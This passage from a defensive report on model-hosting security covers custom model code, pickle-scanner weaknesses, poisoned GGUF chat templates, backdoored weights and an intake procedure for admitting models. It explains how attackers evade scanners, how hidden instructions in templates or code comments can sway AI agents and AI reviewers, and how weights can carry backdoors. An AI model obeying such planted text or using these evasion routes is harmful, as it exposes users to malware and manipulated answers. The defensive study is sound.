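| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |

About 2% of the repositories on the five sites, 46,097 in total, have custom code. An organisation that refuses custom code therefore gives up a small part of the catalogue, although it may lose the models it wants most. On Hugging Face, 64.4% of the repositories with custom code were for text generation. New ones appeared fastest in April 2025, when publishers created 4,898. Siddiq and colleagues link the peaks to the release of well-known models such as Llama 4 and Qwen 3, which other people then adapted. This explanation is plausible, but they infer it from the dates and have no direct proof.

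These figures count repositories, and many repositories hold the same code. OpenCSG gained 3,863 of its 6,165 in August 2024, after it introduced a feature for copying repositories in bulk from other sites. The count may also include some models that don't need their Python files, since a familiar file name doesn't prove that the model fails without the file. The 1.74% is best read as the share of repositories that appear to offer custom code, and the share that can't load without it is probably lower.

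OpenMMLab, which had 16 repositories, is the only one of the five sites whose maintainers review every contribution before publication. Hugging Face, with more than two million repositories, scans uploads automatically and gives verified badges to organisations. A badge confirms who the publisher is but does not mean anyone has audited the code. Siddiq and colleagues found no documented automatic scanning on the other sites as of October 2025, and none of the five isolated custom code while it ran.

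### What static analysis found

Static analysis means examining code without running it. Siddiq and colleagues first removed files that loading a model would never use, such as old scripts. They started from the files that a library imports and used the program JARVIS to trace function calls. This cut the number of Python files from 128,487 to 67,009, about one and a half per repository.

They then ran four tools on the remaining files. Bandit looks for risky Python code, such as weak encryption or passwords written into the code. Semgrep matches code against a library of patterns. CodeQL converts a program into a database and can trace a value from where it enters the program to where it does damage. YARA, a tool from malware research, searches files for known text and byte sequences. The researchers ran it with 7,657 rules from 25 public collections. They also tried four scanners, including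 ClamAV and PickleScan, that Hugging Face uses or that do similar work. These found nothing in the reachable code, as expected, since most of them inspect saved model files.

| Site | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% | 6.98% |
| OpenCSG | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% | 0.39% |
| ModelScope | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% | 6.26% |
| OpenMMLab | 75.00% | 12.50% | none | 75.00% |
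| PyTorch Hub | 46.15% | 38.46% | none | 11.53% |

Each figure is the share of repositories with custom code in which the tool found at least one match. Of the three large sites, ModelScope has the lowest share with Bandit and by far the highest with Semgrep. Such large differences between the tools suggest that the percentages depend as much on each tool's rules as on how dangerous the code is.

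On Hugging Face, one CodeQL query, "Timing attack against secret", produced 34,132 alerts, or 98.48% of the total. All the other queries together produced roughly 530, and 198 of those came from two queries that mostly list the encryption and hashing methods a program uses. Even if each of the 530 were in a different repository, they would affect only 1.4% of the repositories with custom code, compared with the headline figure of 5.16%.

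A timing attack uncovers a secret by measuring how long a program takes to compare guesses with it. This matters for a server that checks passwords, but a model's code on the user's own machine rarely does anything like that. Siddiq and colleagues take the alerts as a sign that poor handling of secrets is widespread. A more likely cause may be the word "token", which means a secret key in web software and a piece of text in language models. Language-model code compares tokens constantly, and a rule that matches names would confuse the two meanings.

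Bandit's results have the same problem. It reported about 95,000 findings on Hugging Face, and 74,298 of them (78.16%) were assert statements. An assert stops the program if a condition is false, for example if two tensors have different sizes. Bandit flags asserts because Python can run in a mode that skips them, which would matter if a program relied on one for security. In model code they are usually harmless. Another 10,097 findings were suspected hard-coded passwords, but Bandit's rules for these also flag names containing "token". The remaining 10,700 or so findings include the 3,803 warnings about unsafe downloads.

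A Bandit report can be correct but unimportant. For example, each of the 74,298 assert findings may correctly identify an assert statement. Siddiq and colleagues defend Bandit's accuracy with an earlier estimate that 90.79% of its reports are correct, but that estimate doesn't measure their importance.

Semgrep was more useful to a reviewer. Of its roughly 4,600 findings on Hugging Face, 1,946 were about mixing PyTorch with NumPy, another library for arithmetic, which is rarely a security problem. But the 1,557 about the use of pickle in PyTorch code and the 494 about Python's eval function, which runs text as code, deserve attention. Custom code that opens a pickle file can bring back the danger that a safetensors repository was supposed to avoid.

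YARA's matches were the least informative. A rule that recognises a file format for 3D engineering drawings accounted for 82.54% of them, although the files were Python source. The next largest groups were 1,260 matches each for signs of VirtualBox and QEMU, programs that run a simulated computer. Malware sometimes checks for these programs because security researchers use them, so the study's conclusion treats the matches as indicators of evasion. Its results section describes them more cautiously, as indicators but not evidence of malware. The cautious reading seems right, because the two rules matched equally often on each platform (Hugging Face and ModelScope), which suggests that the same files triggered both.

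### Careless code and hidden malice

The study does not identify any of the 46,097 repositories as confirmed malware. This is weak evidence that they were safe, because static analysers mostly detect mistakes that honest programmers make, such as using `eval` on a user's input. An attacker can write a few ordinary lines that read a file and send it to a web address without breaking any rule of good programming, and the code is harmful because of its purpose.

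Signature scanners also fail against attackers because they recognise only attacks that have already been described, and an attacker can test a file with the same free tools before uploading it. The tools find honest mistakes because the programmer hasn't tried to hide them.

Code is easier to hide in Python because a running program can choose which file to import or which function to call. It can also build new code as text and run it. JARVIS may miss imports and calls made this way, and Siddiq and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the code that loading a model might execute.

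This limit matters little in a survey of careless code, since honest publishers rarely conceal their imports. But it is serious for an organisation reviewing one suspicious repository, because an attacker would put code that an import tracer can't see in files like the 61,478 that the study set aside. It is safer to delete every file that the review did not cover before loading the model. If a hidden import needs one of them, the load will fail and alert the reviewer. The reviewer should also refuse any model whose code builds names or programs from text, since an architecture seldom needs to do this.

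### What developers think they are agreeing to

Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 online discussions about the remote-code setting and its PyTorch Hub equivalent, trust_repo, from GitHub, Stack Overflow, and the Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub forums. Two researchers selected the relevant posts, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements.

Some developers believed that the setting only allows the library to read a model's metadata. This is the most dangerous misunderstanding because it gives them no reason to read the code. Others confused the setting with commit pinning, thinking that choosing a version also grants trust or that granting trust also fixes the version. Some assumed that every library treats the setting the same way, which the LMDeploy case disproves. Many did not know what trusting a model involves, such as which files run and whether anything isolates them.

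Developers often complained that a model would not load. Some higher-level tools do not pass the setting on to the function that needs it, and some cloud services forbid custom code. Developers who wanted to avoid the setting copied repositories, edited the files by hand or modified the library to get past the check. A hand-edited copy can be safer than the original if someone has read it, but it no longer receives updates and its origin becomes hard to trace. Others asked for models to be added to the official libraries, which would remove the need for the setting.

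The discussions show that these misunderstandings exist, but not how common they are. Of the 612 items, 519 came from searching GitHub issues and proposed code changes for titles containing the name of the setting. People who turn the setting on without thinking about it rarely write a post with its name in the title. The two people who selected the posts also agreed only moderately, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

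### AI-assisted review

A language model can read 4,527 lines in minutes and, unlike a fixed pattern, can consider what the code is for. The best measurements come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public site for Python packages, where attackers regularly upload malicious code. Older detectors produced too many false alarms to be useful there. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that their false-alarm rates were 15% to 30% and that analysts had to inspect more than 4,000 false alerts a week. Some organisations turned their tools off in response.

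Newer detectors do much better in live use:

| Detector | Packages examined | Confirmed malicious | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MalGuard* | 64,348 | 113 | 31 | 78% |
| *One Detector Fits All* | 91,949 | about 92 | about 74 | 55% |
| *PyFEX* | 90 days of uploads | 212 | 10 | 95% |

*MalGuard* (2025) covered packages from December 2024 and January 2025. Of its 31 false alarms, 25 were test packages that made web requests or started other programs without doing harm, and the other six were pranks. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a 37-day trial that found about 2.5 malicious packages a day, with two false alarms a day.

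*PyFEX* (2026) is the clearest test of a language model as the reviewer. The system explores the paths a package's code could take and records what the code does, and a language model then classifies the record. In eight of the ten false alarms, the model's written reasoning was correct but its final answer was still "malicious", so people who use such a tool should read the reasoning as well as the verdict. The model also missed some tools for guessing passwords or listing a site's contents, which PyPI's security team had removed. It classified them as harmless, perhaps because security testers use similar programs.

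None of these trials gives a true detection rate, because nobody knows how many malicious packages everyone missed. The share of alarms that are correct indicates how much time reviewers waste on false ones, but a detector that raised one alarm a year would score 100% if that alarm was correct. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) reports that in earlier comparisons, language models often raised false alarms and gave answers that changed from one run to the next. Some of the studies it cites rated language models below expert-designed methods.

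Model code has a narrower job than the average package, so a reviewer can ask whether any line does something other than calculate, read the model's own files or report an error. Code that searches for passwords or starts another program has no obvious place in an architecture. But a harmful line is easy to miss among thousands of lines of arithmetic, and legitimate model code often downloads files, which resembles the behaviour behind most of the false alarms in *MalGuard*. The PyPI results are encouraging, but they don't show how well a language model would find an attack inside a 2,000-line modelling file.

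The best detector also depends on how many models are under review. A false-alarm rate of 15% to 30% across Hugging Face's 36,697 repositories with custom code would mean 5,500 to 11,000 false alarms, while 0.1% would mean about 37. A company that considers 50 such models a year can use a much more sensitive tool, since even a 10% rate would give it only five false alarms. *One Detector Fits All* describes a similar trial at a multinational software company, where a detector set to a 10% false-alarm rate for the 1,596 packages the company used gave the security team 1.24 false alarms a day to check.

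An AI reviewer can also be attacked, because it reads text that the attacker wrote. Attackers have already hidden instructions for AI agents in model repositories, as in the GGUF cases from 2026, and they could use a comment in a Python file to try to persuade a reviewer that the code is safe. The reviewing model should therefore have no credentials, and it should not be able to run the code outside a sandbox or approve a repository. It can still point a human reviewer to the 20 lines most worth reading, or compare a new commit with the approved one and explain each change.

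## What file scanning can and cannot catch

A reviewer can read a model's Python files, but a weight file is binary and often several gigabytes long, so checking it takes a program. Most scanners concentrate on pickle, which is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%), including models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Older repositories use the format more. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in about 44.9% of popular repositories of every age in March 2025, though it identified them by file extension, which probably overcounts somewhat.

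### How a pickle scanner works

A scanner can decode the instructions in a pickle file without executing them. PyTorch usually saves weights in a ZIP archive with the pickle data inside, so the scanner first has to find that data. It then records each instruction that would import a function. Some of these instructions contain the function's name, while others take it from the stack, so the scanner has to work out what earlier instructions put there. It compares the names with a list its developers prepared and reports the result.

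Checking function names works well in clear cases, such as allowing a function that rebuilds a tensor or rejecting one that runs an operating-system command. Python's getattr, which looks up a named part of an object, is harder to judge. Qin and colleagues describe an image-recognition model, YOLO11, that uses getattr to fetch one of its own calculation steps. An attacker can also use getattr to help run a command, so the name alone doesn't show whether a file is safe.

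The main open-source scanners use different kinds of list. ModelScan has a denylist of functions known to be dangerous, so it passes any function its developers did not think to list. Fickling has an allowlist and warns about everything else. By default, that list covers only a few of Python's built-in types, and most machine-learning libraries need more. PickleScan uses both kinds of list and reports functions on neither as unknown.

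*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) explains why neither a denylist nor an allowlist can be complete. Python has only a few basic functions that run code, but thousands of library functions call them internally, and a denylist would have to name every one that an attacker could use. An allowlist would have to keep up with every harmless function that dozens of libraries add.

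### What Hugging Face checks

*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that Hugging Face runs five scanners on uploaded models. PickleScan and two commercial products, from JFrog and Protect AI, look for harmful instructions in model files. ClamAV and VirusTotal are general antivirus services. Pradhan and colleagues also uploaded test models to other sites. ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner for models, and OpenCSG had one but did not scan the upload.

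The pickle scan gives each file one of three labels. Of the 8,859 files with a result in Qin and colleagues' sample, 5,840 were "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were retrained YOLO models that use getattr. Another 685 pickle-based files, about 7% of the total, had no valid result. One of them, from IBM, had 2.6 million downloads a month.

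When PickleScan finds an unknown function, Hugging Face lists it and leaves the decision to the user. Liu and colleagues expect people to stop reading these lists after enough harmless warnings, and a third of the scanned files in Qin's sample had a "caution" label. Users who do read the lists may learn little, because many dangerous library functions have harmless-sounding names. Kellas and colleagues checked one such warning, on a language model with more than a million downloads. To confirm that the file was harmless, they had to review its operations and then read the source code of flair, the library that made it.

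### Restricted loading

A scanner reports its result before the file is loaded, and the user can ignore it. A restricted loader applies an allowlist during loading and stops with an error if the file requires anything not on the list. PyTorch's weights-only mode, introduced in version 1.13, works this way. It became the default in version 2.6 and was still the default when Pradhan and colleagues tested it in 2026.

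PyTorch's developers announced the change in a forum post by mikaylagawarecki, *BC-Breaking Change*. According to the post, files of plain tensors should load as before, but files that contain a whole model object fail to load. Files with other objects, such as NumPy arrays, load once the user has added the necessary classes to the allowlist. The change affects only loading. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* still describes pickle as the default for saving, so PyTorch's ordinary save function keeps producing pickle files.

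Weights-only mode also blocks many legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model that the mode would block. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. In response, the developers of some libraries, including flair and NVIDIA's NeMo, have switched the mode off inside their loading functions. A user who loads a flair model gets unrestricted pickle loading without choosing it, much as LMDeploy's users got remote code.

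Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to reduce these refusals by giving each library its own allowlist. The tool reads the library's source code, identifies the kinds of object its models contain, and lists the functions needed to rebuild them. If a file refers to anything else, the loader substitutes a harmless placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. In a test with 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 harmful ones, PickleBall blocked every harmful model and loaded 201 of the harmless ones. Weights-only mode also blocked every harmful model but loaded only 157 harmless ones. PickleBall failed to load 36 of 51 YOLO11 models, mainly because the files and the library used different names for the same functions.

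Generating a list took a median of 14 seconds, so the method is practical for an organisation that uses a handful of libraries, but it requires trust in the library itself. Kellas and colleagues accept that an attacker might do harm by combining permitted functions, although they knew of no such attack.

Restricted loading depends on the loader having no bugs, and PyTorch's loader has had two serious ones. The first, from April 2025, let a crafted file run code despite the mode. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates it 9.3 out of 10 and gives 2.6.0 as the fixed version. Users of older versions were therefore exposed even if they had turned the mode on by hand.

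The second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, became public in January 2026. GCVE's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) explains that the loader could apply instructions meant for dictionaries to other kinds of object, and could accept a file that contained a different amount of data than it declared. Either error could corrupt memory, which an attacker might turn into code execution without calling a forbidden function. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 and gives 2.10.0 as the fixed version, so organisations that rely on weights-only mode need at least that version. An operating system's own packages may not provide it. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch versions packaged in two of its releases, 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, as vulnerable.

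### How often the tools are wrong

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measured both missed attacks and false alarms. Kellas and colleagues and Qin and colleagues used mostly real models from Hugging Face, plus harmful examples from earlier research. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues at eBay built 70 harmful and 65 harmless synthetic test cases for *Beyond F1* (2026). Pradhan and colleagues inserted each of three new attacks, designed to evade scanners, into 1,000 harmless models. They compared the resulting 3,000 files with 3,000 popular text-generation models.

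These tests also include ModelAudit, another open-source scanner, and ModelTracer. ModelTracer loads the file and records the resulting system calls, so it has to run in a sandbox.

| Study | Tool | No verdict | Harmful files missed | Harmless files flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | ModelScan | not given | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| | ModelTracer | not given | 47.6% | 0% |
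| | Weights-only mode | not given | 0% | 37.7% |
| | PickleBall | not given | 0% | 20.2% |
| Qin and colleagues | ModelScan | 20.7% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| | PickleScan | 1.7% | 0% | 28.7% |
| | Fickling | 1.1% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| | DITTO | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Lan and colleagues | ModelScan | 50.4% | 0% | 0% |
| | ModelAudit | 0% | 0% | 92.3% |
| | Fickling | 18.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Pradhan and colleagues | ModelScan | not given | 100% | 0% |
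| | PickleScan | not given | 100% | 0% |
| | Fickling | not given | 0% | 94.5% |
| | Weights-only mode | not given | 32.0% | 1.8% |
| | ModelTracer | not given | 10.6% | 0% |

The last two columns count only files on which the tool gave a verdict.

ModelScan missed about a tenth of the harmful files in two studies and all of them in Pradhan and colleagues' study. Most of this difference comes from the test files. Pradhan and colleagues built their attacks around functions that scanners do not list, so their result shows what a careful attacker can achieve, but it is weak evidence of the share of existing attacks that ModelScan would miss.

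The false alarm rate depends just as much on the sample. Weights-only mode blocked 37.7% of Kellas's harmless models but 1.8% of Pradhan's. All 95 models it blocked in Kellas's test came from four libraries, two for image recognition, one for speech and one for text analysis. A company that uses only ordinary text-generation models would have far fewer harmless models blocked if it enforced the mode.

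In Lan's test, Fickling flagged every harmful case it judged, but it also flagged every harmless one, so the results do not show excellent detection. A rule refusing all pickle files would have given the same answers. Fickling's default setting may still suit someone who wants a list of everything unusual in one file.

Files without a verdict are the largest practical problem in the table. In Lan's test, ModelScan was right about all 67 cases it decided, but it gave no verdict on the other 68, which included 48 of the 70 harmful ones. An automated process that admits a model unless the scanner flags it would have let all 48 through. Refusing undecided files as well would have stopped every harmful case, but also turned away 20 of the 65 harmless ones. ModelAudit flagged every harmful case, but also flagged 60 of the harmless ones. Lan's cases were artificial, so these proportions can't be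 generalised, but ModelScan also gave no verdict on a fifth of Qin's files. An organisation that requires a clean scan for admission should therefore treat "no verdict" as a failure.

False alarms also matter more when attacks are rare. If one pickle file in 1,000 were harmful, then at the rates in Qin's test, PickleScan would raise about 287 false alarms for every real attack, and an analyst would soon learn to expect a harmless file. DITTO, the scanner Qin and colleagues developed, would raise about seven.

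### Why scanners miss attacks

Many misses happen because the scanner and the loading library read the same file differently. Liu and colleagues found 22 loading routes that end in pickle across five libraries (PyTorch, NumPy, Joblib, TensorFlow with Keras, and NeMo). The routes differ in how they pack or compress the data. The researchers tested four scanners on files that all contained an obviously dangerous function, so gaps in the scanners' lists of functions could not explain a miss. All four scanners missed the same 19 routes because they either did not find the pickle data or could not read it.

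In February 2025 ReversingLabs reported two PyTorch models on Hugging Face that opened a connection from the victim's machine to an outside address. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) explains that the files used an unusual archive format, which is probably why PickleScan did not flag them. Their pickle data was also damaged partway through. Python ran the harmful instructions before it reached the damage, but PickleScan reported an error and no dangerous functions. Screenshots suggest that the models had been online for more than eight months. According to heise's *Hugging Face*, Protect AI and ClamAV had found no problem with the model examined. Hugging Face removed both models and improved how PickleScan handles broken files.

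Errors inside the scanner have the same effect. Liu and colleagues found nine conditions that made a scanner stop or crash while the loading library kept running, and seven of them defeated all four scanners. A scanner that fails this way should report an inconclusive result, and the software around it has to treat that as a warning.

A scanner that reads the whole file correctly can still miss a dangerous function that isn't on its list. Liu and colleagues found 133 functions that could help an attacker in Python's own libraries and three widely used packages, using automated code analysis, a language model and some manual work. The best of the four scanners, Protect AI's online service, missed 89% of them, and the others missed nearly all. The tests used PickleScan 0.0.26 and ModelScan 0.8.5. Protect AI updated its service in response, so the 89% figure is no longer exact, but its developers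 will always be adding functions after someone else has found them.

Qin and colleagues found a subtler problem, in which one instruction in a pickle file changes what a later one refers to. ModelScan read both of their examples completely and classified them as harmless. PickleScan raised an alarm, but only because it did not recognise the function that made the change.

An allowlist has a similar weakness, because it approves names and the installed software determines what code each name refers to. In one of Pradhan's attacks, the victim first installs a package that replaces a standard Python component with a hostile version. The model file then refers only to the approved name. Weights-only mode caught 39 of 1,000 such files, and none of Hugging Face's five scanners flagged the example that the researchers uploaded. The attack works only if the victim installs the hostile package, but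 many models come with a list of packages to install. Reviewing that list and installing only known packages prevents the attack.

Fixing the loading libraries instead would help every scanner, but the developers who received Liu's reports responded in different ways. The Keras team closed one route in version 3.9.0. The team behind TorchServe, a program for serving PyTorch models, considered another route an intended feature. NVIDIA fixed one of two routes in NeMo and put off the other for a year, saying a fix would make the application unusable.

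### Judging a function by how the file uses it

DITTO is designed to avoid both the reading errors and the dependence on names. It opens the file with the same loading function the user intends to call, so it reaches the same pickle data, and takes over just before the pickle instructions would run. It runs routine instructions in an imitation of Python's pickle interpreter. When it reaches an import or a call that isn't on PyTorch's weights-only allowlist, it records the step without performing it.

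The full record averages 2,995 steps, most of them ordinary reconstruction. DITTO keeps only the steps connected to a suspicious function, about 404 on average, and uses a language model to classify them as rebuilding a model or as an attack. In the record for a YOLO11 file, getattr fetches part of the model and nothing touches files or the network. In the record for a harmful file, Python's eval function receives a string of code.

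Shortening the record also improved accuracy. The language model raised false alarms on 7 of the 959 harmless files with the shortened record, and on 50 when it received every step. Some of the remaining errors came from the model contradicting itself. In 7 of 20 false-alarm reports, it described harmless behaviour but still gave the verdict "likely malicious", as also happened in the trials on Python packages.

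Accuracy depended heavily on the language model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the default, missed none of the 92 harmful files. GPT-4.1-nano missed 24, which were demonstration files that ran a command without doing real damage. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite classified every file correctly. These results are strong, but Qin and colleagues assembled the test set themselves and included attacks they had invented. They also ran only a preliminary test of whether text in a file could change the language model's verdict, and the attempt against DITTO failed.

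DITTO takes about four seconds per file, while the older scanners take a quarter of a second or less. Four seconds is acceptable for a company that checks a few hundred models. DITTO should run in a sandbox, because a bug in the loading function could affect the machine before DITTO takes over.

### Files without pickle data, or with pickle data hidden inside

Some formats that don't look like pickle can contain it. A Keras model file is an archive that may hold a NumPy file, which may itself hold pickle data. In Liu's tests, ModelScan and Hugging Face's PickleScan both missed pickle data in Keras files. Other formats can run something during a load in their own ways. Kellas and colleagues name HDF5, which older Keras models use, and TorchScript, a PyTorch format. TensorFlow's SavedModel and the exchange format ONNX also allow operations that an attacker might abuse, although the researchers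 knew of no real attacks through them.

A GGUF file has no pickle data, so a pickle scanner is not useful for checking it. The chat template is the part that needs checking. According to JFrog, the only publicly known case of template code running when a GGUF file was loaded involved llama-cpp-python before version 0.2.72. In the 2026 SGLang flaw, the code ran later, when the server handled a request. Scanners can check for attacks on the machine by searching a template for expressions that try to reach Python.

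A template can also change what the model tells its users without running any code outside Jinja. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* considers a scenario in which someone converts a model correctly and shares it widely, but its template contains hidden instructions that influence the answers. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe tested this kind of attack on 18 models from seven families, using four programs that run them. Pillar Security also warns that a repository can display a clean template online while the downloaded file contains a poisoned one. A scan therefore has to examine the downloaded file, and the reviewer should compare its template with the original publisher's.

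Scanning model files also misses harmful code in ordinary scripts. In May 2026 a repository posing as OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and included a Python script that installed password-stealing software on Windows. The Hacker News (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated the figure to make the repository look trustworthy. The harm came from a script that users ran themselves, so checking the weights would not have helped. Scanners for model files also found nothing in the custom code that Siddiq and colleagues studied.

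### What the Malspark scan found

Malspark, a project by the researcher Root0ne, found the five malicious GGUF repositories from November 2026. Faisal reports that Malspark checked all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, and that the 226,310 with GGUF files held 2.56 petabytes of weights. The attackers had added an 11.47 MB Windows trojan after the last tensor, but antivirus engines and pickle scanners did not flag the live files.

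A scanner can easily detect data hidden at the end of a GGUF file if it looks for it. The file lists the position and size of every tensor, so a program can calculate where the data should end and report anything after that. Root0ne's free tool, gguf-radar, checks for extra data and suspicious templates without running the model, and can write a clean copy with the same weights. 黃 (2026) adds in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that the tool can check a model from its web address by examining the start and end of the file, without downloading all of it. The safetensors format doesn't allow extra data at the end, but a safetensors model usually has its template in a separate file, which an attacker can still alter.

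A single scan at upload would have missed part of the attack, because the attackers rewrote the templates of two models on 26 November, after people had started downloading the models. Pinning an earlier, reviewed commit would have kept out the new templates, but users following the latest version would have needed a new scan.

Downloads rose from 2,428 when Malspark published its findings to 2,807 by the end of that weekend. One person can download a file several times, so the number of people affected could be much lower. The removal was incomplete, because on 28 November Ollama's public library still had a copy of one of the three models that targeted AI agents.

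### Why a low count is ambiguous

Five malicious repositories out of 226,310 could mean that attacks on GGUF users are rare, or that the scan missed most of them. The number found is the number that exist multiplied by the share that the scanner detects. If Malspark's method catches every attack, there were five. If it catches one in ten, there were about 50, and the published count would look exactly the same. Other surveys of public models found very different rates:

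| Scan | What it looked for | Models or repositories | Found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malspark | Added data and suspicious templates in GGUF files | 226,310 | 5 | 1 in 45,000 |
| Canary | GGUF templates that change a model's behaviour | 185,000 | 24 | 1 in 7,700 |
| MalHug | Malicious models on Hugging Face | 760,000 | 91 | 1 in 8,400 |
| ModelTracer | Suspicious system requests during loading | 12,793 | 14 | 1 in 900 |

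The MalHug and ModelTracer figures come from Pradhan and colleagues' review of earlier work. *Canary* is an undated web page about a project that audits templates, and its claim of no false positives is hard to assess. The project probably found more than Malspark partly because it looked for templates that rewrite answers under certain conditions. The surveys also covered different models at different times, which may explain some of the gaps between their rates.

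A low count of harmful files can be misleading. For more than eight months, a count based on Hugging Face's own scan results would have treated the two PyTorch models from February 2025 as clean. To find out whether attacks are rare or the scanner is missing them, researchers can plant many kinds of harmful files among harmless ones and measure the share the scanner finds. If it finds 90% of a varied set, a low count is good evidence that such attacks are rare. The planted files have to include methods the scanner's developers did not anticipate, since Lan's and Pradhan's tests gave opposite results for the same scanner.

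### Harmful weights

All these tools look for harmful code, or for text that a program will treat as an instruction. A model can also do harm through its weights alone. Someone can train it on poisoned data, or give it a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a particular word or image appears in the input. Its weights are still ordinary numbers loaded by the usual functions, so a pickle scanner would correctly report that the file calls nothing dangerous. Converting the file to safetensors would copy the backdoor exactly.

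Liu and colleagues note that researchers have also hidden ordinary malware in weights by making small changes to the numbers. Loading the weights does not run that malware, because a separate program must extract and start it. A backdoored model needs no such program, because it produces the harmful answer as part of its normal calculation. Finding the backdoor requires studying the model's behaviour or its internal workings, and a test of the model's answers will miss it unless an input happens to trigger it.

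## Rules for refusing or admitting a model

A careful review of custom model code can take days, and scanners miss attacks that their makers did not foresee. Organisations cannot review every model that carefully, so they need an admission rule, a fixed test that a model must pass before any of their systems may use it. Without one, each developer decides alone whether to use a model, usually while working on something else.

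### An admission procedure

Organisations can automate most of the rule with a small intake service that can reach hosting sites but holds no production credentials. A developer gives the service the name of a model, and it takes these steps in order:

1. Look up the commit hash that the name currently points to, and use that hash for every later request.
2. List the files at that commit and compare them with a list of expected types, such as weights, configuration, tokenizer files, licence and README. Hold anything else for a person to examine.
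3. Read the configuration files for references to Python code. Refuse the model if it can't load without that code and no reviewer has approved the code at that commit.
4. Accept weights only in a data-only format, such as safetensors.
5. Scan the files, including the chat template, and treat an error or a missing verdict as a failure.
6. Record a SHA-256 hash (a fingerprint that changes if any byte changes) for every file, with the commit, the date and the name of anyone who approved it.
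7. Copy the approved files to an internal registry, the organisation's own store of models, which only the intake service can write to.
8. Load models only from that registry, with the remote-code setting explicitly off unless a reviewer approved the code in step 3.

The first four steps need only a few small text files, so the service can reject most unsuitable models before it downloads any weights. It never loads a model itself. GGUF files pass step 4, so the template check in step 5 matters most for them.

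Step 2 uses a list of permitted file types because a harmful repository may contain a script that its configuration doesn't reference. Step 6 covers each file separately so that a change to the README alone doesn't trigger another review of the code.

Adapters and configuration entries can lead to other repositories, and the service should put each of those through the same steps.

For sensitive systems, Unit 42 also recommends keeping an internal copy of the model, made only after thorough scanning and verification, so that later changes to the original can't reach production. However, the copy remains when a hosting site removes a malicious original, so the intake service should check every day whether each original is still online and scan the stored files again. According to Google Cloud's *Use Hugging Face Models*, Google similarly checks the repositories listed in its own catalogue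 every day with Hugging Face's malware scanner and immediately removes any that the scanner flags.

### Three models worked through

Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is an easy case. Transformers has its own class for the Qwen3 architecture, and Alibaba supplies the weights as safetensors. The service finds the expected files and no reference to Python. It also checks that no configuration field names another repository, since the kernels flaw in Transformers worked through such a field. At 16 bits per weight, the 32 billion weights take up about 64 GB, so the download takes most of the time. A person reviews the model only if a check fails. If the developer had instead asked for a quantised copy from an unknown account, the service would also compare its chat template with Alibaba's and hold the model if they differed.

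DeepSeek-OCR-2 comes with 4,527 lines of Python. If the organisation's version of Transformers has no class for it, the model fails step 3 and the service refuses it. The developer can ask for a review, which would take about two working days. If the reviewer approves the code, the service stores only the Python files the reviewer read and records that this model may load with the setting on. The approval covers only those files. When DeepSeek uploads a new commit, the service compares hashes and sends any changed Python or configuration file back to the reviewer with the differences marked.

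The third model is old and exists only as a pickle file, like the popular flair model that Kellas and colleagues examined. It fails step 4 even if a scan finds nothing, because scanners sometimes pass harmful pickle files and flair's loading function switches off PyTorch's weights-only protection. The developer should first look for a safetensors copy from the same publisher. If there is none, someone can convert the file on an isolated machine and submit the result as a new model, with the original's hash in its record. The team may also have to write new loading code if flair's function accepts only the original format.

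### Where to enforce the rule

A developer can bypass a written rule by setting one option in a program. The organisation therefore has to enforce the rule in more than one place that the developer doesn't control, because each has gaps.

The firm's network is the best place to start, since a computer that can't reach a hosting site can't download from it. Blocking one address is not enough, because Cloudera's *Allowlist of URLs for Model Hub in air-gapped installations* lists eleven host-name patterns for Hugging Face alone. One covers all of CloudFront, Amazon's content-delivery network, so blocking it would also block many unrelated sites. For servers, it is easier to block all outgoing traffic by default and let only the intake service through. Laptops need a less strict rule because people have good reasons to read model pages. Hugging Face lets a company register its network addresses,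 require anyone visiting from them to log in as a member of the company, and set a policy on what they can access. These controls don't cover a laptop on a home connection unless its traffic passes through the company's network.

The registry can apply its own rules to each file that arrives. *Extend EPM policies to Hugging Face artifacts*, a guide from Cloudsmith, which sells package registries, gives an example policy that matches models that Hugging Face's scanners have flagged as unsafe. This is too weak as the only test, because some files get no valid scan result and the policy would let them through.

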